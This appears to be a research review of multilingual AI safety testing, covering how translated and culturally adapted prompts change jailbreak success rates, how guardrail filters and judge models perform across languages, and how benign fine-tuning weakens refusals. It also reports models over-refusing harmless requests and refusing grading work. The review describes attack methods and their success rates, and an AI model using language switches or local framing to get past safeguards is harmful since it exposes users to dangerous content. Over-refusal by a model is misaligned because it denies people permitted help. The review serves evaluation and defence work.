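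Caution explains much less of the result for open models. Their harm scores fell by an average of 13.7 points, but their refusals of harmful prompts rose by only 3.3 points. When the team excluded refusals, 12 of the 14 models still had significantly lower harm scores in Korean, so most models produced less harmful material in Korean even when they answered.

Weaker attacks could cause this drop, but so could weaker knowledge, as when Llama could not write song lyrics in Yoruba. The Korean answers had fewer than half as many characters as the English ones, but each Korean character represents a whole syllable, so this is weak evidence that they contained less. The drop also appeared when the team recorded only whether an answer contained any harmful item, so shorter answers with fewer items probably don't fully explain it. Grading the models' answers to harmless technical questions in both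 languages would show how much of the drop is due to weaker knowledge.

General caution seems to explain part of the closed models' drop in scores, and prompt tuning probably explains much of the open models'. Neither drop is evidence that safeguards are better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in Korean.

### Studies in which Korean details raised attack success

CAGE found the opposite effect. It adapts English prompts to other countries by first replacing concrete details with labelled gaps. For example, a rumour that world leaders colonised Mars in 2023 becomes a rumour that some "fake event" happened at some "time". A language model then fills the gaps with material from Korean laws, court decisions, news and online forums.

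Kim, Lim and colleagues compared these prompts with direct translations on four small open models. Without additional attack techniques, the attack success rate rose from 28.2% to 43.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 14.6% to 25.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 14.6% to 20.1% for Gemma-2-9B and from 11.9% to 23.1% for EXAONE-3.5-7.8B, a Korean model. When GPT-4.1 adapted the prompts without the local material, the rates were lower than CAGE's for all four models.

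The adapted prompts were both more detailed and more Korean, so the team ran a second test to separate the effects of these two differences. They gave three of the models generic and detailed prompts in English and Korean. The detailed English prompts had American or other Western settings.

| Model | English, generic | English, detailed | Korean, generic | Korean, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
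| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.7% | 8.6% | 32.4% | 43.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.5% | 6.9% | 9.8% | 20.1% |
| EXAONE-3.5-7.8B | 13.6% | 21.9% | 18.1% | 23.1% |

Llama's success rate was 35 points higher for detailed Korean prompts than for detailed English ones. Kim, Lim and colleagues call this difference the culture effect and attribute it to gaps in the model's cultural knowledge. But the two sets of prompts differ in both language and setting. Unlike ROK-FORTRESS, the test has no English prompts with Korean details, so it cannot show how much of the 35 points comes from setting. It also cannot rule out an effect of detail itself, because extra detail raised the English rates for Gemma and EXAONE too. Llama was the only model whose rate fell in English and rose in Korean with added detail.

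The follow-up study *Culturally-Adapted Red-Teaming Across East and Southeast Asian Contexts* (Choi, Lim and Kim, 2026) compares prompts within the same language. It uses the CAGE method to make 500 matched pairs in each of Korean, Japanese, Thai and Khmer. Each pair has a direct translation and a locally adapted version of the same English prompt. The adapted versions succeeded more often in all 16 combinations of language and model, by 9.3 points on average. The increase ranged from 2.6 points for EXAONE to 18.6 for Gemma-3-12B, both in Khmer.

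The effect varied by type of harm. Adaptation raised the rate in 44 of 48 combinations of language and category. For misinformation, it raised the rate by 20.3 points in Thai but lowered it by 15.5 points in Korean, a difference that an average for "Asian languages" would hide.

Some of the increase may come from the adapted prompts being clearer rather than more local. Choi and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the clarity of each prompt's request for the intended type of harm from 0 to 5. In the Japanese toxic-language category, the direct translations averaged 0.56 and the adapted versions 4.25. Models seldom produce toxic language when a prompt barely requests it. In Korean, the overall averages were much closer (4.17 and 4.62), but adaptation still raised the attack success rate by 9.1 points, so clarity alone probably doesn't explain the result. The two studies also share a method and two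 authors, both from the Seoul company Datumo, which makes the follow-up less independent.

KSAFE-MM tests prompts that combine text and images. Kim, An and colleagues report that attack success rose from 29.4% for English prompts to 38.2% for Korean prompts with local adaptations, but this comparison again changes both language and setting. In a closer comparison on one model, attack success was 37.4% without the adaptations and 40.1% with them, a rise of only 2.7 points. There was little to adapt, because only 8% to 10% of the original prompts contained anything specific to a culture.

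The team therefore built a second set around 533 topics that are sensitive in Korea. Nine of the 12 models had a lower attack success rate on this set than on the general one. Kim, An and colleagues caution against attributing the gap to culture, because the two sets differ in topics, images and wording. HyperCLOVA X THINK had the lowest attack success rate on the Korean topics, at 10.4%, but it also refused 51.0% of the prompts, more than any other model. Models with low attack success rates tended to refuse harmless requests too.

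These designs differ in several ways that could explain the conflicting results.

| | ROK-FORTRESS | CAGE and its follow-up | KSAFE-MM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the setting | Korean details replace American ones | Local details added to mostly generic prompts | Korean details replace foreign ones; new Korean topics |
| Harms | National security and crime | Twelve types, including hate speech and misinformation | Eleven types, with images |
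| Who writes the prompts | People | Language models, using local sources | Language models, with some human checks |
| Models | 14, mostly large | Mainly small open ones | 12, mostly small or mid-sized |
| Measure | Severity of harm | Attack success rate | Attack success rate |

The type of harm is probably not the main reason for the difference. Among the Korean prompts in the follow-up to CAGE, adaptation raised attack success by 19.5 points for security threats, a category close to the subject of ROK-FORTRESS. The Korean origin of a model does not explain the difference either. Korean details made the small EXAONE-3.5 less safe, while its much larger relative K-EXAONE had the biggest drop from the change of setting in ROK-FORTRESS, at 12 points.

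The most important difference may be that ROK-FORTRESS swaps one set of details for another, while CAGE usually compares a generic prompt with a detailed one. Model size could also matter, since a larger model is more likely to know the Korean laws and groups that a prompt mentions. Running both sets of prompts on the same models and scoring the answers the same way would show which matters more. So far, the studies show that local details can change a model's behaviour, but they differ on whether those details make it more or less safe.

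### Bringing in people who know the setting

Testers can also begin by consulting local people instead of using an English list. The Singapore challenge described earlier took this approach to stereotypes. Before the testing, experts from each of the nine countries met online to agree on the three kinds of bias that mattered most in their country. India's group added caste and South Korea's added physical appearance, which might not be priorities in an American test.

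IMDA, the Singaporean government agency that ran the challenge, brought 54 of the participants to Singapore in November 2024, and 308 more took part online that December. IMDA asked the testers to behave like ordinary users rather than attackers. Trained annotators accepted 1,335 answers as biased from the in-person event and 1,887 from the online one. At the in-person event, 86.1% of the successful attempts took only one message. Flattering questions, such as which South Korean province has the prettiest people, worked particularly well.

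Prompts in regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the successes and English prompts for the rest. The figure doesn't account for how many prompts the testers tried in each language, so it isn't a failure rate. If they tried 700 prompts in regional languages and 300 in English, and a tenth of each succeeded, 70% of the successes would be in regional languages even though the models were equally biased in both. IMDA says the testers' language skills influenced the figure and treats the results as indicative. The challenge provides better evidence of which stereotypes to test for than of how much worse models are outside English.

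Human testing of this kind is slow and expensive, and some teams are trying to automate it. According to Asia Business Daily's *KT Unveils Korea-Specific AI Benchmark Covering Rental Fraud and Dokdo Dispute*, the process behind KSAFE-MM can produce local tests without cultural experts, and its developers have tried a Japanese version. Automation could save a lot of time. At the rates given for ROK-FORTRESS, adapting its 670 local tasks by hand would take 335 to 670 hours for each new country. But the KSAFE-MM team still had people check its 550 proposed topics, and these reviewers discarded 17.

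Other work uses local knowledge in training. *Korean Culture into LLM Alignment* takes CAGE's categories of harm and adds guidelines, based on Korean law and social norms, for a good answer to each. Three frontier models write candidate answers under these guidelines, and the answers are then used as training material. The aim is to teach a model what to say to a Korean user as well as what to refuse.

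In July 2026, Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* announced the External Red Team Alliance, which pays outside researchers to widen the company's own testing. Microsoft has funded 18 university laboratories on six continents and is building a network of specialists in particular languages, regions and types of attack who will take part directly in its red-teaming.

The gifts come with no conditions, which protects the laboratories' independence but means that no laboratory has to study language or local setting. NYU (2026) reports that one of its groups received $25,000 for research on the longer-term risks of highly capable AI. If all 18 gifts were that size, they would total $450,000. The specialist network is more likely to find the local failures described here, because its members will test models themselves. Microsoft has not said how many people will join,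 which languages they will cover or whether it will publish their findings.

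## The view that the whole product must be tested, not only the model

People who use the library's chatbot are using a model to which the library has added standing instructions, filters and perhaps a search tool. The library may also have fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on the library's own examples. Each of these changes can affect the answers, and may affect them more in one language than in another. Some researchers therefore argue that testing the model without them may not predict how the product will behave in Yoruba or Hindi.

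The Frontier Model Forum notes that it is unclear whether failures outside English come from the model, the filters or both. Suppose the chatbot gives away the ending for 1% of adversarial prompts in English and 8% in Yoruba. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| | Model reveals the ending: English | Model reveals the ending: Yoruba | Filter blocks the answer: English | Filter blocks the answer: Yoruba |
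|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 10% | 10% | 90% | 20% |
| Weak model | 10% | 80% | 90% | 90% |

If the filter is weak, the library needs one that works in Yoruba, but if the model is weak, it needs more refusal training. Testing only the product would not show which repair to make, because either weakness would produce the same results, and testing only the model would miss a weak filter. The Forum recommends testing the two separately.

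### How far a product can differ from its model

Adding a single filter can greatly change the results. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, placed a filter called Jev in front of a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and tested it with English prompts. The model answered 73.2% of 720 harmful prompts without the filter and 2.4% with it, but refusals of 250 harmless prompts rose from 1.2% to 10.8%. A second version, which also reviewed the model's answers to 8.1% of all the prompts, let through more harmful requests than the first (5.6%) but refused fewer harmless ones (4.0%).

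Results can also differ when the model is nominally the same. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5.3 Instant on the ChatGPT website with the same model accessed through OpenAI's API, the interface that other software uses. They asked 401 multiple-choice questions about safety and social bias, three times in each setting, with and without web search. On the safety questions, the API was more accurate without search (88.5% against 85.9%), but the website was more accurate with search (84.4% against 80.6%).

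Some of this was ordinary randomness. Without search, the API and the website disagreed on 10.3% of comparisons on the safety questions, but two runs on the website also disagreed on 8.2%. The study covers only English, and choosing the right answer to a safety question is different from refusing a harmful request. Encarnación and colleagues argue that a safeguard is useless if resubmitting the question gets around it, but they recorded only six refusals in 4,812 responses, too few to show how often that happens.

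### How language affects the use of a search tool

A model with a search tool can refuse a harmful request immediately, or it can fetch a web page and then decide what to say. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) studied the danger that the page might contain the harmful information the user wants. This is a simpler danger than a page with hidden instructions in another language.

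They gave ten models 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a page that would directly help with it. They translated the requests into Chinese, Hindi, Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole but kept the page, the standing instructions and the description of the tool in English. On average, the models fetched the page for 46.9% of the English requests and 67.4% of the translated ones. The table shows the averages for the four closed models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1.

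| Request language | Fetched the page | Gave a harmful answer after fetching | Did both, as a share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 39% | 47% | 18% |
| Chinese | 44% | 69% | 30% |
| Hindi | 43% | 65% | 28% |
| Igbo | 73% | 76% | 55% |
| Swahili | 55% | 67% | 37% |
| Lao | 76% | 55% | 43% |
| Haitian Creole | 79% | 45% | 36% |

The Haitian Creole results show why testers need to measure separately whether a model fetches a page and how it answers afterward. After fetching a page, the models were about as likely to give a harmful answer as in English. But they fetched pages twice as often, so the overall share of harmful answers was twice as high. Testers who graded only the answers that followed a fetch would have missed this difference.

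Nawal and colleagues asked for harmless summaries of the same pages to check whether models use tools more readily in other languages, whatever the request. The closed models fetched the page about 95% of the time in both English and Igbo, so the increase in fetching seemed specific to harmful requests. This control is limited because a rate of 95% has little room to rise. Still, the gap between the fetch rates for harmless and harmful requests was 56.5 percentage points in English and 22.0 in Igbo, so the models were less selective in Igbo.

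Poor translation explains only part of the increase. When the team kept only the Igbo requests that three judge models accepted as faithful, the increase over English fell from 27.5 to 23.3 points, though no native speakers checked the requests. The pattern also held when the closed models had to find an address themselves. They tried to fetch something for 14.9% of harmful requests in English and 23.9% to 57.9% in the other languages.

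A second experiment tested the effect of the answer's language alone. The request stayed in English, the page was in another language, and the instructions told the model which of the two languages to answer in. Among requests for which the closed models fetched the page under both instructions, 50.3% of the English answers were harmful, compared with 57.4% of the answers in the page's language. The increase was 12.3 points for Chinese and Hindi but only 1.4 for Igbo and Swahili, which could be chance. Translating the page without specifying the answer's language caused no consistent increase in harmful answers, probably because the models mostly still answered in English.

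These findings matter to any company that adapts a product for a new market, because it may well tell the chatbot to reply in the customer's language and may also translate the standing instructions. Translating the instructions and the tool's description raised the closed models' fetching rate for harmful requests by a further 5.8 to 12.1 points, depending on the language, and a test with English instructions would miss this increase.

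Low harm rates in the four smallest models were often due to inability. When they had to answer in Chinese or Hindi, an automated check classed only 40.0% of a sample of their non-harmful answers as genuine refusals. In another 51.5%, the models cited language difficulties or gave unusable answers.

The study's harm rates are probably higher than ordinary searches would produce, because every page directly helped with the request. None of the ten models is at the current frontier, and the study used no separate filter, so it shows the effect of giving a model a tool, but not how a finished product would perform.

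### Whether filters work in other languages

Many filters are language models and can also work less well in some languages than in others. Mozilla.ai's *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* tested three filters on 30 questions that asylum seekers or their interviewers might ask, in English and Farsi. Three models answered the questions, and the filters checked the answers against a written policy. Such a policy has to be specific to the setting, because advice to contact one's home embassy looks harmless under most general rules but could expose a political refugee to arrest.

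A Farsi-speaking author also scored the answers and, for all three models, gave the Farsi answers lower marks on average than the English ones. The FlowJudge filter missed much of this difference. On a five-point scale, it scored the English answers about 0.4 points higher than the human did, and the Farsi answers 0.4 to 1.2 points higher. If it were a product's only check, it would probably let through more poor answers in Farsi than in English.

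The team also gave the filters the same policy in English and in Farsi, which should not have affected the verdicts. Glider, another filter, changed its score by at least two points for between 22 and 32 of the 60 answers from each model. FlowJudge's score changed that much for no more than two answers, though a filter that scores nearly every answer highly will also be consistent. A filter using GPT-5-nano switched between pass and fail for 6 to 13 of the 60 on average. The explanations were also unreliable, and Glider criticised one answer for misusing names that did not appear in it.

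Because the test used only 30 questions and one human scorer, it is better evidence that filters can be inconsistent than of how often they are. Glider and FlowJudge also ran only once, so randomness may account for some of the changes. The filters could not look up whether a law or a charity's address was correct, and Mozilla.ai later tried giving them web search. According to *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (2026), 90% of verdicts in a demonstration with 35 participants were the same with and without web search. GPT-5 Nano rarely used the search tool, which may explain some of the agreement.

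In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in ten African languages. They started with questions written by African doctors, teachers, lawyers and other experts, then used language models to produce policies, along with conversations that followed or broke them. The F1 scores below run from 0 to 100, and a high score means that a filter catches most violations and raises few false alarms.

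| Filter | Conversation and policy in English | African-language conversation, English policy | Both in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| DynaGuard | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3Guard | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |

An English score would be a poor basis for choosing among these filters. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard was among the best in English but did worse than PolyGuard when everything was in an African language. Translating the policy worsened the results of both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard but improved those of DynaGuard and Qwen3Guard.

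Google Translate produced the African-language versions, and it often translated the policies less well than the conversations. Abdullahi and colleagues removed the poorest translations, but bad translation may still explain part of the decline. It cannot explain why the filters reacted so differently to the same text.

Developers' claims about language coverage are also of limited help. Sabadin and colleagues note that PolyGuard's developers report coverage of 17 languages and Qwen3Guard's report 119, but that the multilingual data behind such filters is largely machine-translated from English safety material. Qwen3Guard's score still fell by more than half when only the conversations were in African languages, although some of the ten African languages tested may not be among its 119.

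### How later fine-tuning can weaken refusals

A company might fine-tune a model on Hindi customer service conversations without intending to change its safeguards. But fine-tuning adjusts the parameters that produce refusals, and several languages share many of them. If the new examples contain no refusals, the training does nothing to preserve that behaviour. *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks* (Poppi, Yong and colleagues, 2024) found that deliberately harmful training in one language weakened refusals in all the languages tested.

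Training on harmless data can have a similar effect. For *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) produced 1,000 harmless questions and answers in English and translated them into eight languages. They trained copies of six small models, each on a single language, then sent each copy 440 harmful prompts in English and in its training language.

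Before this training, Gemma-3-1B complied with 30.2% of the harmful English prompts. Training on the English examples raised the figure to 65.5%, and training on the Hindi ones raised it to 76.8%. With gentler training settings, the figures were 44.1% for English and 44.8% for Hindi, so the model still refused less often than before, but the choice of language made almost no difference. Compliance fell in other models. Qwen3-0.6B's dropped from 83.2% to 36.5% after Hindi training, but it also complied with fewer harmless requests, so the training may simply have damaged the model.

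After training in another language, the larger Gemma-3-4B generally complied with fewer harmful prompts in English. But after Portuguese training, it complied with four times as many harmful prompts in Portuguese as before. A company that retested only in English could wrongly conclude that the model had become safer. General knowledge scores did not reliably reveal the problem either. All six models tested had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the effect may be smaller in frontier models.

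The problem can arise even when a company is trying to serve speakers of more languages. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) cites research in which fine-tuning a model to learn a low-resource language weakened its refusals, although the training material contained nothing harmful.

Developers also update products after testing them. *Silent Updates* (2026) reports that outsiders often cannot use public documents or an API to verify that the version people are using is the one the company evaluated.

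### Average failure and the worst case

Testers who don't know where people will use a model can still work out how much it matters. Suppose the same model gives harmful answers to 2% of risky requests in the library's chatbot, which has a good filter, and to 12% in a homework app, which has none. If *p* is the share of risky requests that come through the app, the average failure rate is:

average failure rate = (1 − *p*) × 2% + *p* × 12%

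If 95% of the requests come through the library and 5% through the app, the average failure rate is 2.5%. If the requests are evenly split, it is 7%. An attacker who can choose the app faces a failure rate of 12%, however few other people use it. The same calculation works for two languages instead of two products.

The average is the right figure for accidental harm, because ordinary users do not choose a product for its weaknesses. Out of 100,000 risky requests, the expected number of failures is 2,500 with the 95/5 split and 7,000 with the even one. A tester who knows only that the app's share will be between 5% and 50% can report a failure rate of 2.5% to 7%. But the average does not show who is harmed. With the 95/5 split, the app receives 5% of the requests but produces 600 of the 2,500 failures, or 24%.

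For deliberate misuse, the worst case is the better figure. Dan and colleagues describe a similar distinction in earlier research between people who get unsafe answers just by writing in their own language and attackers who combine a choice of language with malicious instructions. The 12% applies only if attackers can reach the weak setting. They may not be able to get into an app reserved for hospital staff, but anyone can use a translation program. But 12% is only the highest rate among the settings tested, and an untested one could be worse.

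### The case for testing the model alone

Tests of the bare model have advantages that product tests lack. Developers can run them before release, when most of the products don't exist yet and there is still time to change the training. Product tests would also be numerous and need repeating, because 20 products in 10 languages make 200 combinations, and every change to a filter or an instruction could make some results out of date.

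Model tests are also easier to compare. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in which safety institutes and government offices gave two models the same tasks involving fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in nine languages. Both models had the same simple set-up and simulated tools, so any difference between them could not come from better tools or clearer instructions. Simulation made the test less realistic, but it prevented the models from causing real damage. A realistic product test also has the advantage that a model may be less likely to recognise it as a test.

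The case for testing the bare model is strongest for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. These models have no single product to test, and users can leave out any filter the developer recommends. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) also warns that safety properties do not automatically carry over to modified versions.

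Even tests of the bare model can underestimate how often an open-weight model will fail in use, because harmless fine-tuning can raise the failure rate, as it did for Gemma-3-1B. Hawkins and colleagues recommend that people who fine-tune and deploy models experiment with training in a range of languages and test the results in several. Developers of open-weight models could do the same before release to learn how easily other people's harmless changes might undo the models' safeguards.

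## Can failure rates be compared across languages?

All four views depend on comparing failure rates, usually between English and another language. If a library's chatbot reveals a book's ending for 5% of English prompts and 12% of Yoruba ones, it may be less safe in Yoruba, but the prompts may also have been stronger attacks in one language, or the grader may have made more mistakes in one. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ask when such comparisons are justified in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They write about comparing models and attack methods, but their argument applies just as well to languages.

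### Whether two rates measure the same thing

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate, like the survival rate in a medical trial. Doctors measure survival among the trial's patients to estimate survival among everyone with the disease. Red-teamers likewise measure how often attacks succeed on a few hundred prompts to estimate how often a model would fail on all prompts of that kind. A comparison is sound if the two underlying rates are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each measured rate is a good estimate of the underlying one (measurement validity). A trial comparing three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another would lack conceptual coherence, no matter how many patients it enrolled.

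Testers therefore have to specify which harmful goals they are testing, what counts as success, and how many tries the attacker gets. In one published comparison, a method that varied the model's sampling settings succeeded 89% of the time and an established method 31%. But the new method generated 392 answers to each prompt, of which the most promising was graded, while the established method generated one. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance (1 − 0.99^392) of working at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 supposedly harmful prompts to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, with the randomness turned up and no attack technique. At least one try succeeded for 83% of the prompts.

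The 79% success rate of the 2023 attack on GPT-4 can't be compared directly with the English rate either, because the attacker could try several languages. If four languages each succeeded a third of the time, independently of one another, an attacker who tried all four would succeed 1 − (2/3)^4, or 80%, of the time. Even a third would be far above the English rate of under 1%, so the attack clearly worked, but the gap between any one language and English is smaller than the gap between 79% and the English rate.

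The prompts also have to be harmful. One of the 160 asks how adult content creators manage their online presence. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten prompts on political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if answered, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. Translation can also remove the harm from a prompt in one language but not in another. In the safety institutes' joint exercise, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, a request to "forge" handwriting became a request to "copy" it in Malay. A prompt about copying *The Waste Land* no longer tested copyright for the Cantonese annotator, who applied Canadian law, under which the poem's copyright expired in 2016.

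Failure rates do not need to be comparable across languages if the aim is only to find failures. A single confirmed harmful answer in Yoruba gives the developer something to fix, whatever the failure rate in English.

### How grading errors can create a language gap

Suppose the library's chatbot gives away the ending in exactly 5% of its answers in both English and Yoruba, and a judge model grades 1,000 answers in each language. The judge's sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless answers that it passes. In English, its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 98%. In Yoruba, which the judge reads less well, its sensitivity is 60% and its specificity is 90%.

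| | English | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers flagged | 45 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Harmless answers flagged by mistake | 19 of 950 | 95 of 950 |
| Reported attack success rate | 6.4% | 12.5% |

The chatbot now seems about twice as unsafe in Yoruba, although there is no difference. The general formula is:

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Grading errors can also hide a real gap. If the true failure rates were 10% in English and 20% in Yoruba, and a judge caught every harmful answer in English but only half in Yoruba, with no false alarms, the measured rate would be 10% in both.

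A judge can be equally accurate in both cases and still make the comparison misleading. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each have a true failure rate of 50%, and the judge grades 80% of each model's answers correctly. It reports 46% for the first model and 60% for the second, because it misses more failures in the first and raises more false alarms in the second. As evidence that this happens in practice, they cite a study whose judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made this mistake with other models.

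False alarms matter most when failures are rare, because nearly all the answers are then harmless. A judge that flags very few answers can't be raising many false alarms, but it could be missing harmful answers. Neuwinger and colleagues' judge, for example, flagged 0.4% of all answers for two models.

Testers who know the judge's error rates can reverse the calculation:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

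The false-alarm rate is 1 minus the specificity. For Yoruba, the formula gives (12.5 − 10) ÷ (60 − 10), or 5%, which is correct. But if the testers had estimated the false-alarm rate at 8% instead of 10%, they would have got 8.7%. Estimating a false-alarm rate of about 10% to within 2 points takes roughly 860 human-graded harmless answers in each language. More elaborate statistics don't avoid the problem, since both the Stanford team's item response model and Migone's already unstable rankings start from automatic grades.

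### What people found when they checked a judge

The joint exercise aimed to measure how far a judge model can be trusted in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the work, according to an early summary by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), in English and nine other languages, which required about 6,000 newly translated prompts. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, meaning attempts to override a model's instructions. A third model graded the answers, and people fluent in each language graded them again.

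The automatic grades looked fairly similar across languages, but human reviewers disagreed with 18.9% of them in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French, 6.7% in Korean, and 5% or less in the other four languages. Those four included Kiswahili, so the automatic judge was not simply worse in languages with fewer resources. By the human grades, the share of acceptable answers in every language was within about 10 to 15 percentage points of the English figure. The disagreement in Japanese and Telugu was at least that large, so the automatic grades alone could not have provided a reliable measure of the gap with English.

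The ranking of languages by disagreement is itself doubtful because the tests used different mixes of prompts. Jailbreaking caused the most disagreement in every non-English language where the institutes tested it, and the Japanese test included 251 jailbreaking prompts while the Farsi test had none. On 800 Japanese answers about crime, privacy and intellectual property, people and the judge disagreed about acceptability 59 times (7.4%), a lower rate than for Farsi overall.

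The Japanese team published its counts for those 800 answers, so we can work out what kind of mistakes the judge made. The last three rows of the table follow from the counts.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable answers, according to people | 81 of 400 | 30 of 400 |
| Of these, flagged by the judge | 41 | 11 |
| Acceptable answers flagged by mistake | 0 | 0 |
| Raw agreement | 90.0% | 95.3% |
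| F1 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.62 | 0.52 |

F1 combines precision, the share of flagged answers that really are harmful, with recall, which is another name for sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For Model 1, precision is 41/41 = 1 and recall is 41/81 = 0.51, which gives 0.67. A perfect judge would score 1.

Cohen's kappa measures how far two graders agree beyond what chance would produce:

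kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For Model 1, people passed 79.8% of the answers and the judge passed 89.8%. Two graders passing answers at random at those rates would agree 73.7% of the time. The people and the judge agreed 90.0% of the time, so kappa is (0.900 − 0.737) ÷ (1 − 0.737) = 0.62, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The judge's raw agreement with people was higher for Model 2, but it missed a larger share of that model's harmful answers. Most of Model 2's answers were acceptable, so a judge that passed all of them would still have agreed with people 92.5% of the time. A claim that a judge is "95% accurate" is therefore of little use when failures are rare.

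All 59 mistakes were answers that the judge had passed. Testers who had people recheck only the flagged answers to save time would have found none of them. The Japanese annotators found no false alarms, but they could see the judge's grades, which may have made them less willing to overrule it.

Across the languages, disagreements were most often about answers that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway. The judge often accepted the warning as enough. It also gave different grades to two similar stories about a gunslinger with illegal ammunition, one in English with a hero called Caleb and the other in Farsi with a hero with an Afghan name.

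The judge also missed many refusals. People counted 152 refusals among Model 1's Japanese answers, but the judge found only 67 of them. In Farsi, it missed refusals that came later in the answer. Farsi answers often explained the problem before declining, perhaps because a blunt refusal sounds impolite. An over-refusal rate based on this judge's labels would be too low in these languages, making the model look more helpful than it is.

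Human grades were sometimes inconsistent. Four Korean reviewers sometimes disagreed sharply, and some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. French and English graders reached different verdicts on similar answers because they disagreed about how much detail makes an answer usable. More than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in the answers, but the rest may have come from the graders. Most languages had few reviewers, and the results come from a single run.

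### Larger disagreements over agents

The network's next exercise tested agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or a web browser. Seah and colleagues report that one judge model disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and another on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were usually more lenient than people, but both were stricter in Mandarin, so no single correction would work for every language.

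Agents are harder to grade because the judge has to follow a series of actions as well as the final answer. For example, when some agents began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, people counted this as a failure but some judges did not. The organisers had also moved the judges' grades out of the main annotation sheet this time, so people may have felt freer to disagree. The models, risks and languages had changed too, so it is impossible to say how much of the increase in disagreement comes from the harder task.

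The exercise's main measure, the pass rate, is also hard to interpret. An agent passed a malicious task by refusing it, but failed an ordinary task with a hidden risk if it refused or couldn't operate the tools. A low pass rate could therefore mean that the agent was dangerous, overcautious or incompetent. Errors in the translated tools sometimes made them fail, which could make an agent look less safe in the affected language for reasons unrelated to its safeguards. English had a slightly higher pass rate overall, at about 40%, but only one of the two models did better in English. With 156 tasks per model and language, the margin of error on a rate of 40% is about 8 percentage points.

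### Why a judge chosen in English may fail in Korean

ROK-FORTRESS chose its judge after testing 24 candidates and all 2,024 possible panels of three. Before these tests, two people answered 1,489 yes-or-no questions for 97 of its tasks about whether a model's answer contained a particular kind of harmful information. They agreed 94.0% of the time (kappa = 0.874), which is a realistic upper limit for a judge model's agreement with people.

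The best panel of judges for the original English prompts had an F1 of 0.882. On prompts with both Korean language and Korean details, the same panel's F1 fell to 0.754, but a different panel, which included two Korean models, reached 0.855. Most of the drop therefore came from using judges picked for English. The localised Korean answers were only a little harder to grade than the English ones when the judges were chosen for them.

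Some of the drop is probably due to chance. The best of 2,024 panels will usually score well partly because of the particular tasks in the sample, so it will tend to do worse on a new set, even in English. The sample was also small. If every task appeared in all of its versions, the totals imply that only 36 of the 97 tasks had a fully localised Korean version.

Lee and colleagues used the same panel of judges throughout, consisting of HyperCLOVA X, o4-mini and Kimi K2. Its F1 ranged from 0.783 to 0.864 across the four versions. They also had people regrade answers from five models, and all five still had lower harm scores in Korean, although the difference was statistically significant for only two. This makes it unlikely that the judges created the drop, but it is weaker evidence that the drop is about 10 points. F1 doesn't help establish the size because it doesn't distinguish missed harm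 in Korean from false alarms, which would push the Korean score in opposite directions.

Another weakness of the panel is that all three judges are also among the 14 models under test, and Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that judge models can favour their own answers. The joint exercise on conversations avoided this by using a judge from a different family. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest F1 of any single judge (0.824), but it graded only 77.4% of the material because it refused the rest. If the refused items were the most dangerous ones, leaving them out would distort the results.

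### What would settle the disputes

The network of institutes has since renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its first guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), tells evaluators to check automatic grades against human judgments on a representative sample. It does not cover red-teaming, and the network's next guidance will focus particularly on agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). So red-teamers who compare languages still lack an agreed standard from the network.

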